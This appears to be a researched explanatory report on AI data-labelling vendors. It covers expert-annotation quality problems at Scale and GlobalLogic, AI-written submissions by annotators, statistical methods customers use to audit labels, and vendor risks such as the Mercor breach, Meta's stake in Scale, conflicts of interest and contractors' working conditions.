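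Scale AI's work for Google is the best-documented case of an expert project with poor screening. Scale was supposed to staff the project, Bulba Experts, with authorities in the relevant fields. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents, which Landymore summarises in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The documents describe contributors flooding the project with "spam", including gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Landymore says this went on for 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, though those dates are about 13 months apart.

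A former manager who reviewed contributors' work at Remotasks, Scale's subsidiary, told Inc. that customers required certain degrees but nobody verified them. The manager also recalled Scale's allocations team adding 800 spammers to the manager's team at once. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid, and that some whom Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from several countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Excluding a whole country is a poor substitute for checking individuals, because it shuts out honest experts and spammers can get around it with a VPN.

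Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. The documents show that bad work entered the project, but not how much of it reached Google, so the safeguards may have worked. However, the former manager said there were too few people to track the spammers down, which is a reason to doubt that Scale removed all the spam.

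### Time limits for Google's raters

GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, hired more qualified people for Google and then gave them little time for the work. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian investigation for which Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers. GlobalLogic's raters judge the output of Google's AI products. Generalist raters started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who included teachers, writers and people with doctorates in physics, started at $21.

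One GlobalLogic rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15 within about six months. Within that limit she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each, sometimes more. If a task had two such responses, reading them at 250 words a minute would take four minutes and leave 11 to check every claim and decide on a rating. Another rater had ten minutes a task. At $21 an hour, halving the limit from 30 minutes reduces the pay for each task from $10.50 to $5.25, so GlobalLogic had a reason to do it even if accuracy suffered. The company declined to comment.

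Many raters also had to judge subjects they did not know. In December 2024, Google told contractors working on Gemini that they could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise, and should instead rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One super rater had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics despite having no knowledge of either. A writer with less than a week's training had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Hiring workers for their expertise helps only if the vendor gives them questions in their field.

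GlobalLogic assigned several raters to the same cases and held meetings when they disagreed. One worker told Bansal that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". A meeting can help if one rater has found a source that the other missed. But if one rater just gives in, the vendor loses the second judgment it paid for, and its records wrongly show that the two agreed.

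Google said the ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, rushed ratings would mislead Google about how good its products are rather than directly teach a model mistakes. A contract worker at Appen had made a similar complaint, warning the US Congress in May 2023 that the pace of work would make Bard, Gemini's predecessor, "faulty" and "dangerous".

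### AI-written submissions

Shorter deadlines also give annotators a reason to use a chatbot. Dzieza interviewed a retail expert who had to design requests for analytics dashboards that a model could not fulfil. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make the task harder, and had another chatbot rewrite the result to sound more human.

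Expert vendors forbid workers from using AI to complete tasks. Mercor told Cox that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has done this. Two of the three contractors on OpenAI projects who spoke to Cox about the rules said that people had lost their jobs for it. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". These accounts show that reviewers see the problem regularly, but not what percentage of expert work is AI-written.

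*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) looked for AI use among people who answer surveys. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin recruited 250 Americans from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a site that finds participants for research. Both groups took the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy, which logged typing, copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of participants from Prolific and 84% from Mechanical Turk.

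Both groups earned $1.25 for the five minutes, so pay does not explain the gap. Every participant had an approval rate above 98% on their site, so even a very high rating can be useless for screening workers. 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. If so, a majority vote among them would not combine independent judgments. Annotators at an expert vendor face more monitoring and have more income to lose, so the 84% figure is probably much too high for them.

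Another survey, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), found that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers had noticed AI-generated ones. The other 56 may have received none or failed to recognise them. Only five of the 44 had used automated detectors, and most relied on signs such as an AI-like writing style.

Some people are good at spotting that style. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people with a lot of experience writing with AI recognised 92.7% of AI-generated articles and mistook 3.3% of human-written ones for AI. Four people without that experience did little better than guessing, recognising 56.7% of the AI-generated articles and mistaking 52.5% of the human-written ones for AI. Reviewers checking rating comments today may well do worse, because the AI-generated articles came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model,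 and were longer than most rating comments.

Even the experienced readers, with their low error rate, would make many false accusations when most work is honest. If 100 of 1,000 submissions were AI-written, these readers would catch about 93 and wrongly accuse about 30 human writers, so roughly one accusation in four would be false. The inexperienced readers would catch 57 and wrongly accuse about 470. A vendor that dismisses people after one suspicious submission would therefore lose many honest experts.

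OpenAI's contractors work under rules that partly address this. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because the detectors are unreliable. Scale's supervisors on Bulba, by contrast, were advised to screen entries with ZeroGPT, a similar tool. OpenAI's reviewers also cannot tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide AI use. This makes cheating harder but leaves a wrongly accused expert with little to argue against.

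The signs that reviewers use to detect AI can be misleading. Reviewers on the OpenAI projects look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though a difference that large could have arisen by chance. A simple comprehension question was more informative. Only 67% of the suspected AI users answered it correctly, against 91% of the others, even though leading chatbots got it right when the researchers tried it. The suspected AI users may have used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest, in which case gold questions could still catch some of them.

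Blocking pasting was less successful. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another 51 people on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used AI. They also found that 29% gave useless answers, such as replying "yes" to an open question. Pasting is also a weaker clue in expert work. Retyping a chatbot's answer saves no time on a five-minute survey, but someone with a four-hour legal task could generate a rubric on a phone and type it out in 20 minutes without pasting anything.

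## How do customers audit the labels they receive?

Customers see little of a vendor's own quality control, so those who want to know whether the labels are right have to check them separately. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an OpenAI paper, describes how Scale AI checked the preference labels that OpenAI bought for an experiment. Scale tested freelancers with gold questions and threw away the work of those who did badly. The paper adds that Scale's customers do not see such details.

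The audit starts before the first full batch, when the customer agrees written instructions with the vendor, tests them in a small pilot and corrects the annotators' early misunderstandings. Labels then arrive in weekly batches. The customer's staff check a sample of each, return the bad batches, and train a trial model on the rest to see whether the labels improve it. Few buyers have described this work publicly. Lambert gives the fullest account of a contract, and OpenAI and Meta have published some details of older projects.

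### Instructions and pilots

After signing a contract, the buyer and the vendor settle the instructions for annotators. According to Lambert, these are detailed and cover unusual cases and priorities. An audit depends on them because they set the standard for judging whether a label is wrong. For example, if a shop that buys labels doesn't specify whether a correct refund matters more than courtesy, it cannot fairly reject a label that favoured a polite reply wrongly refusing a refund.

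OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, show how detailed such priorities can be. Annotators judging the finished models normally had to rank truthful and harmless answers above helpful ones. They could prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI had told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data. An auditor who applied the final instructions to those earlier labels would count many correct ones as errors, so the customer needs a record of which version each annotator was following.

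The form of the question also affects how easily a customer can check the answers. In the 2019 experiment, OpenAI first asked annotators to score each text from 1 to 10. Two good annotators could use the scale differently, and when most scores were 7 or 8, someone who always gave a 7 or 8 could look competent. OpenAI later switched to asking which of four texts was best.

A pilot tests whether annotators can follow the instructions. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) recommend that managers or experts label a small, difficult set first and that the intended annotators then try it. A pilot with only managers would be a poor test, because they may rely on knowledge they never wrote down. The pilot also shows how long each item takes, and therefore what the full order will cost. Of the papers Klie and colleagues surveyed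 that introduced text data sets and used human annotators, only 22% mentioned a pilot. Other teams may have run one without reporting it, and a company about to spend $500,000 has more reason to run one than most academics do.

Some customers also choose the annotators. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. It tested how often candidates agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and graded the replies they wrote to sensitive requests. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement and six out of seven for the replies. OpenAI also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. During the project, researchers answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room.

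### Weekly batches

In Lambert's example, a contract worth about $500,000 runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries that contain more data in the later weeks. The customer uses the early weeks for calibration, reading the first labels to find out what annotators have misunderstood and asking the vendor to correct it. Lambert expects customers to throw out a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. If the first two weeks brought 10,000 of 50,000 labels and the customer discarded half of them, the discarded labels would cost it $50,000 unless the contract let it refuse to pay for them.

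Before the first delivery, the customer needs a working model, because preference labels are most useful when annotators compare answers from the customer's current model. It also needs its training and testing software in place. The customer cannot easily pause if something goes wrong, because vendors book their annotators weeks ahead, especially for mathematics and programming. Lambert hopes to see the data improve the model by week four or five. When Hugging Face first tried this, it saw no meaningful gains on its tests, Lambert recalls in Interconnects. In the last weeks it had to keep collecting labels on answers from models the team did not trust.

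Labels are better delivered in batches than in a continuous stream, because the customer can inspect a batch before using any of it. OpenAI learned this in 2019, after feeding labels into training as they arrived. By the time Scale identified a bad annotator, some of that person's labels had already reached the reward model, and OpenAI often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished.

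*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model of that name, reports that Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, averaging over 70,000 each. Later batches were larger because Meta added annotators and the existing ones worked faster. Annotators also increasingly marked the two answers as nearly equal or said they were unsure. Meta thinks this happened because the model had improved and both answers were often good. A customer who saw agreement fall over those weeks could wrongly blame the annotators. To check whether the annotators have become less reliable, the customer can slip the same few hundred old comparisons into every batch, because their difficulty does not change.

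For Llama 3, Meta collected new labels in six rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta analysed the quality of the labels, revised its prompts and gave annotators specific feedback. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference labels it had so far, so bad labels from an early round would have stayed in use in every later round unless Meta found and removed them.

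### What agreement can show

Having several people label the same items is a common check that does not need a known answer. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project, annotators chose the better of two summaries. They made the same choice as OpenAI's researchers about 73% of the time, leaving out pairs where either had no preference. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects this figure for the 50% agreement expected by chance. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that would be possible:

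κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On one popular scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement, but Klie and colleagues point out that such cut-offs are arbitrary.

The correction for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the other. If two annotators checking for dangerous medical advice each mark 95% of answers as safe, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). If they actually agree on 92% of answers, their kappa is only 0.16. A vendor could truthfully report "92% agreement" even though its annotators could hardly tell which answers were dangerous.

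Low agreement does not always mean careless work. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about summaries only 73% of the time, no more often than annotators agreed with them. Taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but excluding the weaker annotators did not raise it. For InstructGPT, annotators who had passed OpenAI's screening agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that had taken no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening may still have been useful, since it partly tested skill with sensitive topics, but agreement would have been a poor measure of its value.

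High agreement can also hide a shared mistake. If two annotators are equally accurate and err independently, 73% agreement implies that each is right about 84% of the time. But if both always choose the more courteous answer on a fifth of the pairs, and that answer is wrong, they could still agree 73% of the time overall while each was right only 63% of the time. The customer would see the same agreement and the same kappa in both cases.

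Annotators in OpenAI's 2019 experiment shared a habit of this kind. When they compared summaries of news articles, the majority preferred an article's first three sentences, copied word for word, to a summary written by a person 89% of the time. The instructions did not penalise copying, and OpenAI suspected that annotators had found it quick to check for. Its quality checks missed the habit. When two of the paper's authors labelled 100 sets of four Reddit summaries, they agreed with each other 61% of the time but with Scale's annotators only 38% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Annotators who agree with one another more than with the customer may share a habit that the customer does not want. Here the gap between 46% and 38% could have been chance, so a customer would need more than 100 items to be sure.

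In *TaP* (2025), a study of machine-made preference data, people and models labelled the same 300 pairs. People agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, and models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Agreement between people and models was close to 80% or higher, which supports using a model as a first check. But models that learned from similar text may make similar mistakes, so their higher agreement does not show that they judge better than people.

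Agreement between annotators is the wrong test for some questions. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes annotators who apply the developer's own judgment, annotators who provide evidence about a fact, and annotators who represent the public. A developer can check the first kind against labels made by its own staff. Agreement can also help check the first two kinds, because those annotators should converge on one answer. But if the developer wants to know what the public finds offensive, it may need to measure disagreement. Removing annotators who differ from the majority would make the data look more consistent but represent the public less well.

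*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to find careless labellers without a known answer for any item. Annotators choose between two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Suppose staff judge a few dozen pairs and find that the stronger model wins about 70% of the time. A careful annotator should then choose the stronger model about 70% of the time, and someone clicking at random about 50%. Over 100 pairs, a random clicker has only about a 3% chance of choosing the stronger model 60 times or more, while a careful annotator has about a 99% chance. Cai and Li designed the method for chatbot users, whom a developer cannot test with gold questions, but a customer could also apply it to a vendor's annotators. The method would not catch someone who always chose the longer answer if the stronger model tended to write more.

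### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Checking every label in a batch would often cost almost as much as labelling it again. Customers can instead use acceptance sampling, which the US military first used for equipment deliveries. They check a random sample and accept or reject the whole batch based on the number of errors they find. For example, a customer who receives 10,000 labels might check 100 of them and accept the batch if at most five are wrong.

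Under this rule, the vendor has about a 2% risk of having a batch with 2% errors rejected, and the customer has about a 6% risk of accepting a batch with 10% errors. A batch with 5% errors passes 62% of the time. Checking 200 items and allowing ten errors reduces the chance of accepting a batch with 10% errors to below 1%, but a batch with 5% errors still passes 58% of the time. The two sides should therefore agree in advance which error rates are clearly acceptable and which are clearly unacceptable, and choose a sample large enough to distinguish between them.

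Customers can estimate the error rate more precisely by checking more labels. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, calculate the margins of error for a batch of 1,000 labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 100 has a margin of about four percentage points either way, so the customer's estimate could fall anywhere from about 1% to 9%. A sample of 200 reduces the margin to 2.75 points.

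Acceptance sampling can take half as many checks as estimating the error rate. The biggest savings come from inspecting items one at a time and stopping once the result is clear. Klie and colleagues tried this on a well-known collection of news text in which 6.4% of sentences had labelling errors. Their rule aimed to accept batches with 2% errors and reject those with 5%. An inspector had to read 278 sentences with a fixed sample, but only 98 on average when inspecting one at a time, because enough errors soon turned up to reject the collection.

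Many dataset makers check less than this. In the 2023 survey, only 18% of the papers with human annotation reported an error rate. Those that inspected a sample typically checked about 200 items, and none gave a statistical reason for that sample size. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, or the whole set if it is smaller. The survey covers published research, so commercial buyers may do better or worse.

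A bigger sample does not help if the inspectors misjudge the labels. TACRED's creators inspected 300 labels from their data set, which covers relationships between people and organisations, and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later checked all the labels and put the figure at 23.9%. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain about 72 errors, but the creators found about 20. Bad luck in sampling cannot explain this gap, although Klie and colleagues use the case to argue for larger samples. The creators must have missed errors or applied a more lenient standard.

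When a batch fails, the customer can return it for correction, ask the vendor to give it to more experienced annotators, or reject it. Correcting only the errors in the sample leaves most of the errors in the batch. If 5% of 10,000 labels are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain about five of the 500 errors. The vendor has to find the cause, such as an ambiguous instruction or one careless annotator, and redo all the labels it affected. The customer then needs to draw a new sample, because the vendor knows which items failed in the old one. The contract should specify who pays for this work. Lambert reports that some vendors delivered the promised data only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

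### Checking expert work

In the kettle comparison, the shop's refund policy determines which reply is right, so any careful employee can check a label in about four minutes, and 100 checks take less than a day. The legal question with its 30-criterion rubric has no such policy to check against, so the customer needs a second lawyer who knows the same area of law and preferably does not work for the vendor. If each check takes an hour at $150 an hour, checking 100 items costs $15,000. That is a small amount compared with the $1.125 million price of 1,000 such items, so finding independent specialists may be harder than paying them.

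The second lawyer's checks can be wrong too, and acceptance sampling is sensitive to this. Under the rule that allows five errors in 100, if the checker misses half of the real errors, a batch with 10% errors looks like one with 5%, and its chance of passing rises from 6% to 62%. If the checker finds every error but also marks 5% of the correct items as wrong, a batch with 2% errors looks like one with about 7%, and its chance of passing falls from 98% to about 30%. So when the checker and the author disagree, the customer should send the item to a third expert before counting it as an error. Having the checker answer the legal question before reading the author's answer also helps, since a confident wrong answer can be persuasive.

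The customer also has to decide what counts as an error in a long item. If a rubric has 30 criteria and each has a 98% chance of being sound, the whole rubric has only about a 55% chance of being sound. Rejecting every flawed rubric would therefore discard almost half, mostly for small faults. It is more useful to count serious errors, such as a wrong statement of the law or a criterion that penalises a correct answer, and to set a separate limit for minor ones.

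The customer can also measure agreement on parts of the task, for example by having two lawyers score the same five answers with the rubric. If their scores differ widely, the criteria are probably too vague. For an RL environment, the customer can submit a correct solution and several plausible wrong ones to check that the automatic grader accepts only the correct one.

Experts need calibration as much as other annotators do. A good lawyer may not know how the customer wants to award partial credit. In the 2023 survey, Klie and colleagues found only one paper that mentioned training its experts.

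### Trial training runs

Accurate labels can still be useless, for example if they only cover tasks the model already does well. A customer can test this by training two copies of its model, one with the new batch and one without, and comparing their answers to questions that were in neither copy's training data.

Customers can test preference labels more cheaply, without training the language model, by training a reward model on some annotators' labels and measuring how well it predicts the choices of others. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT by dividing its annotators into five groups. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of annotators in the held-out group. The small drop suggests that the reward models had mostly learned preferences the annotators shared. If all the annotators preferred courteous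 refusals, though, a reward model could pass this test by learning to score them highly.

The same problem affects the evaluation of the final model. OpenAI warned in 2019 that it was "perilous" to have Scale's annotators evaluate a model trained on their own labels, because the model might just have learned their quirks. For InstructGPT, OpenAI brought in evaluators who had produced none of the training data. They preferred the new model to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as strongly as the original annotators did. These evaluators had not gone through the same screening, but they came from the same vendors, so they were not fully independent.

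A single trial run can mislead, because training involves chance. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts with different numbers of labels. Annotators preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 15,000 in 79% of cases, but preferred the one trained on 30,000 to the one trained on 60,000 in 60% of cases. More labels from the same source are unlikely to have made the model worse. OpenAI noted that results varied considerably between runs and that repeating them with human judges was expensive. A customer who rejects a batch after one disappointing run might be rejecting good data.

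Poor results can also come from the customer's own methods. Lambert attributes Hugging Face's disappointing results to its lack of preparation rather than to the labels. A team new to this work could first train on a data set that has already improved other models. If that brings no gain, the problem is probably in the team's training process.

### Comparing vendors

Big developers buy from several vendors at once, so they can send the same items to each. For a fair comparison, every vendor should get the same instructions and deadline, and the people who check the results should not know which vendor supplied them. The customer should also hide the test items among ordinary work. A vendor that recognises a trial can assign its best annotators to it, and quality may drop once it has won the contract.

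Such a test can need hundreds of items. Suppose one vendor makes errors in 5% of items and another in 10%. If the customer checks 100 items from each, the worse vendor will do at least as well as the better one about one time in nine. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the customer needs about 430 items per vendor. At $10 a label, that costs $4,300 per vendor. At $1,125 for a legal question and rubric, it costs about $480,000 per vendor, nearly as much as Lambert's six-week contract. Small buyers of expert data may therefore have to rely on reputation, or on a trial too small to separate good vendors from mediocre ones.

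Customers rarely publish comparisons of vendors, and contracts and competition give them little reason to. Lambert worked with the vendor Toloka at Hugging Face and with Prolific at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and wrote in Interconnects that data vendors mostly seemed alike. This is one buyer's impression from 2024, and it predates most of the recent growth in expert work. But it suggests that customers should ask for evidence before paying several times more for one vendor's labels.

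### What outsiders cannot see

People outside the developer and the vendor can inspect very little of this. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on post-training that laboratories normally keep their labelling instructions private. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy. Error rates, rejected batches and trial-run results are usually secret as well.

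OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and anyone can test whether a finished model follows it. But if the model flatters its users, an outsider cannot tell whether the labelling instructions encouraged flattery, the annotators ignored them, or a later stage of training caused it. Lambert calls the link from data to behaviour "largely unaudited". To trace the fault, an outsider would need the instructions, the individual labels and a record of which batches were used to train the model.

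Vendors' standard contracts often prohibit buyers from publishing the data, so even a developer that wanted to release all this might not be free to. Nvidia has released some of the largest recent sets of human preference labels, under the name HelpSteer. But according to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

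## What do customers check about the vendor itself?

A vendor that delivers accurate labels can still harm its customer, because it has to know what the customer is building and often works for the customer's rivals too. Customers therefore have reason to check who owns a vendor, how it protects their files and how it treats its annotators. Customers rarely publish these checks, so most of the evidence comes from cases in 2025 and 2026 where something went wrong at Scale AI or Mercor.

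### What a vendor learns

Suppose a model maker orders 1,000 legal questions that its unreleased model gets wrong. The annotators have to try each question on that model, so they learn how good it is before the public does. The order also reveals that the company is working on law, the finished questions show where the model is weak, and the rubrics show what the company considers a good answer. A rival with the files could train its own model on them.

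AI companies guard this material because it can show competitors how they train their models, according to *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), a WIRED report. Vendors use codenames for projects, and managers often refer to the customer only as "the client". But a single project can involve hundreds of people. If each of 300 annotators had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the instructions, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26%.

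A customer can reduce the damage by dividing a project so that no annotator sees all of it, and by having annotators use the model through the customer's own website, where the customer can log and cut off access. It can also give each vendor a slightly different copy of the instructions, so that a leaked copy identifies its source.

### Scale's public documents

In June 2025, Business Insider found that anyone with the link could open dozens of Scale AI's project files in Google Docs. The files included confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI, as well as private email addresses (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). Open links make it easy to send instructions to thousands of freelancers who have no company account. Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems. There is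 no public evidence that a rival used the files.

Anyone could also edit some of the documents, which may be a worse problem than the leak. If someone changed a shop's refund period for damaged goods from 60 days to 30, careful annotators would all follow the false rule, and the customer's agreement checks would not reveal the error. A customer can easily check for open files by trying the vendor's links in a browser that is not signed in.

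### Meta's stake in Scale

Earlier that month, Meta had agreed to pay nearly $15 billion for 49% of Scale, and The Information reported that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, would take a senior position at Meta. The shares had no voting rights, but Wang kept a seat on Scale's board. Scale said it would remain independent and protect its customers' data.

Scale's other customers had reason to worry even if it kept that promise. Wang knew what kinds of data Meta's rivals had been buying. A confidentiality agreement could stop him from handing over documents, but he would still remember which orders had grown and which ones customers had dropped.

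Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google was Scale's largest customer and had planned to spend about $200 million with it that year. Google moved to end the relationship within days of the Meta deal. OpenAI said it had already been reducing its work with Scale, so not every departure was due to Meta. Business Insider published its findings about the open documents after Google's decision, so the documents cannot explain it. In July, Scale cut about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and said it had expanded its generative AI business too quickly.

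A customer can prepare for a sale like this with a change-of-ownership clause that lets it leave the contract without penalty if a competitor buys a large stake in the vendor. The clause would also require the vendor to return or delete the customer's files, but it would not protect information that the vendor's staff remember.

### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026, attackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free library maintained by another organisation that connects programs to AI services. A hacking group known as TeamPCP had planted malicious code in two versions of the library, designed to collect passwords and access keys from companies that installed either one. LiteLLM typically had millions of downloads a day, and its maintainers removed the code within hours of its discovery (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A company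 that waited a few days before installing routine updates would probably have avoided the malicious code.

Mercor confirmed the incident to its staff on 31 March and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. It said it had moved promptly to contain the problem and that outside experts were investigating. A group calling itself Lapsus$ then offered Mercor's data for sale, claiming to have a database of more than 200 gigabytes, almost a terabyte of source code, and three terabytes of video and other material. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims.

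Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the attackers had obtained its training data. It said the incident did not affect its users' data. Anthropic also investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). WIRED reported that it was unclear whether the stolen data would help a competitor much.

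Halborn's *Explained* (2026), a security firm's blog post about the hack, also warns that attackers who know how OpenAI collects data could find ways to corrupt it. The post describes outsiders using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model without permission. Its evidence linking this to Mercor is weak, but customers should still check whether stolen files could help someone gain access to a model as well as copy its training data.

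Meta's pause seems to have lasted. According to 茄子, it was still in force in late July, and on 3 November 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) listed it among Mercor's troubles without mentioning a resumption. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, wrote that Mercor lost its business with Meta because of the breach.

Mercor kept growing despite the breach. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded its revenue for all of 2025, and in November it raised money at twice its previous valuation. Scale lost several large customers after selling a stake to one of their competitors, whereas Meta is the only large customer known to have stopped working with Mercor over the breach. One explanation is that customers worry more about a competitor's lasting influence than about a security failure that the vendor can fix. Another is that many of them needed Mercor's experts and could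 not replace them quickly.

### Working for rivals

A vendor can have a conflict of interest without a change of owner. Mercor's biggest customers are rival model makers, and it now also sells to other kinds of companies. Foody presents this as an advantage for both groups: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." The experience may well improve Mercor's work, but a customer has to ask whether the lessons include anything it paid Mercor to discover. Even if Mercor were banned from reselling that customer's questions, a lawyer who had spent months writing rubrics for one model maker could use the same skill for the next.

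In December 2026, the head of micro1, Ali Ansari, and a founder of Scale publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Kulikova, 2026), a Russian summary of Forbes reporting. Mercor's head confirmed that the company has Chinese clients but said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue, and denied that Mercor had helped them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Micro1 competes with Mercor, so it benefits if American customers grow suspicious of Mercor.

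If the 1% figure is right, other American vendors sell far more to China. One percent of Mercor's annualized revenue is about $20 million. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the largest Chinese developers spend $500 million a year with American labelling firms, which would put Mercor's share at about 4%. That share may grow, because Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is seeking more Chinese model makers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

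Vendors that both test models and sell training for them have another conflict of interest. According to Riley, Mercor builds a benchmark for each of its new business customers based on the customer's own standards, then uses it as the starting point for further training. Such a vendor could make the model look worse than it is before training, or write training tasks so close to the test that the score rises more than the model's real ability. A customer can guard against both by keeping a second test that the vendor has never seen. 虎嗅网 reports that the Chinese market already has a cruder version of the problem. Its unnamed sources say that companies buy questions to raise their leaderboard scores and that experts lend their names to machine-made data.

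### Lawsuits and cancelled projects

The Mercor breach also exposed the contractors who did the work. By late April, they had filed at least seven class actions, alleging that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers (Bindley, 2026, *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*). The screenshots could matter to customers too, because the software a vendor installs to check its annotators may copy customers' confidential tasks.

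The suits also accuse Mercor of sharing monitoring data with clients, using recorded interviews to train AI models, and training clients' models on material that other companies may own. The last claim could draw customers into a dispute over who owns their training data. Mercor said it "strongly" disputes the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits.

Other cases concern pay. In the United States, employees are generally entitled to a minimum wage and overtime, while independent contractors are not. Workers have sued both Scale and Surge over how they were classified. If a court awarded 30,000 people $25 an hour for 20 hours of unpaid training each, the vendor would owe $15 million before legal costs.

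Lawsuits can also contribute to a vendor's closure. In November 2026, Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Former Facebook moderators in Kenya had been suing Sama and Meta since 2022 over their treatment. A customer whose vendor closes has to find new annotators and make sure that its own files are not sold with the vendor's computers.

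Contractors can lose their work much faster than that. Katya, a former content marketer hired by Mercor, had been on her first project for two days when it paused, and a few days later a manager said it was cancelled. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's feature, reports that she had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Mercor later offered her another project, with 45 minutes' notice of an introductory meeting on a Sunday evening.

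Customers value being able to stop work this quickly, but they may lose annotators who have learned the instructions and take other jobs before the project restarts. The replacements will repeat the early mistakes. After the breach, contractors on Meta's projects could not log hours, and Mercor looked for other work for them. A project leader told one group only that Mercor was "reassessing the project scope".

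### Who checks working conditions?

Some developers publish standards for their vendors. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a document on the models' testing and safety, Anthropic says that it works only with data platforms that share its belief in fair pay and are committed to safe working practices, wherever the workers are, and that its contracts include standards for workers' wellbeing. In that passage, Anthropic does not name the vendors, set a minimum wage or report inspection results, so an outsider cannot tell whether the vendors comply.

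Developers can also leave these matters to the vendor. When TIME reported on Sama's work for OpenAI in 2023, OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health support. This arrangement makes commercial sense because Sama employed the workers, but it leaves a developer with only the vendor's account of how it treats them, unless the developer inspects pay records or speaks to workers.

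Workers may be unable to report a breach of the standards to the developer. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training. If the developer had promised fair treatment, she would not have known that the promise applied to her or where to complain. A developer could keep its name secret and still give annotators an independent, anonymous way to report problems.

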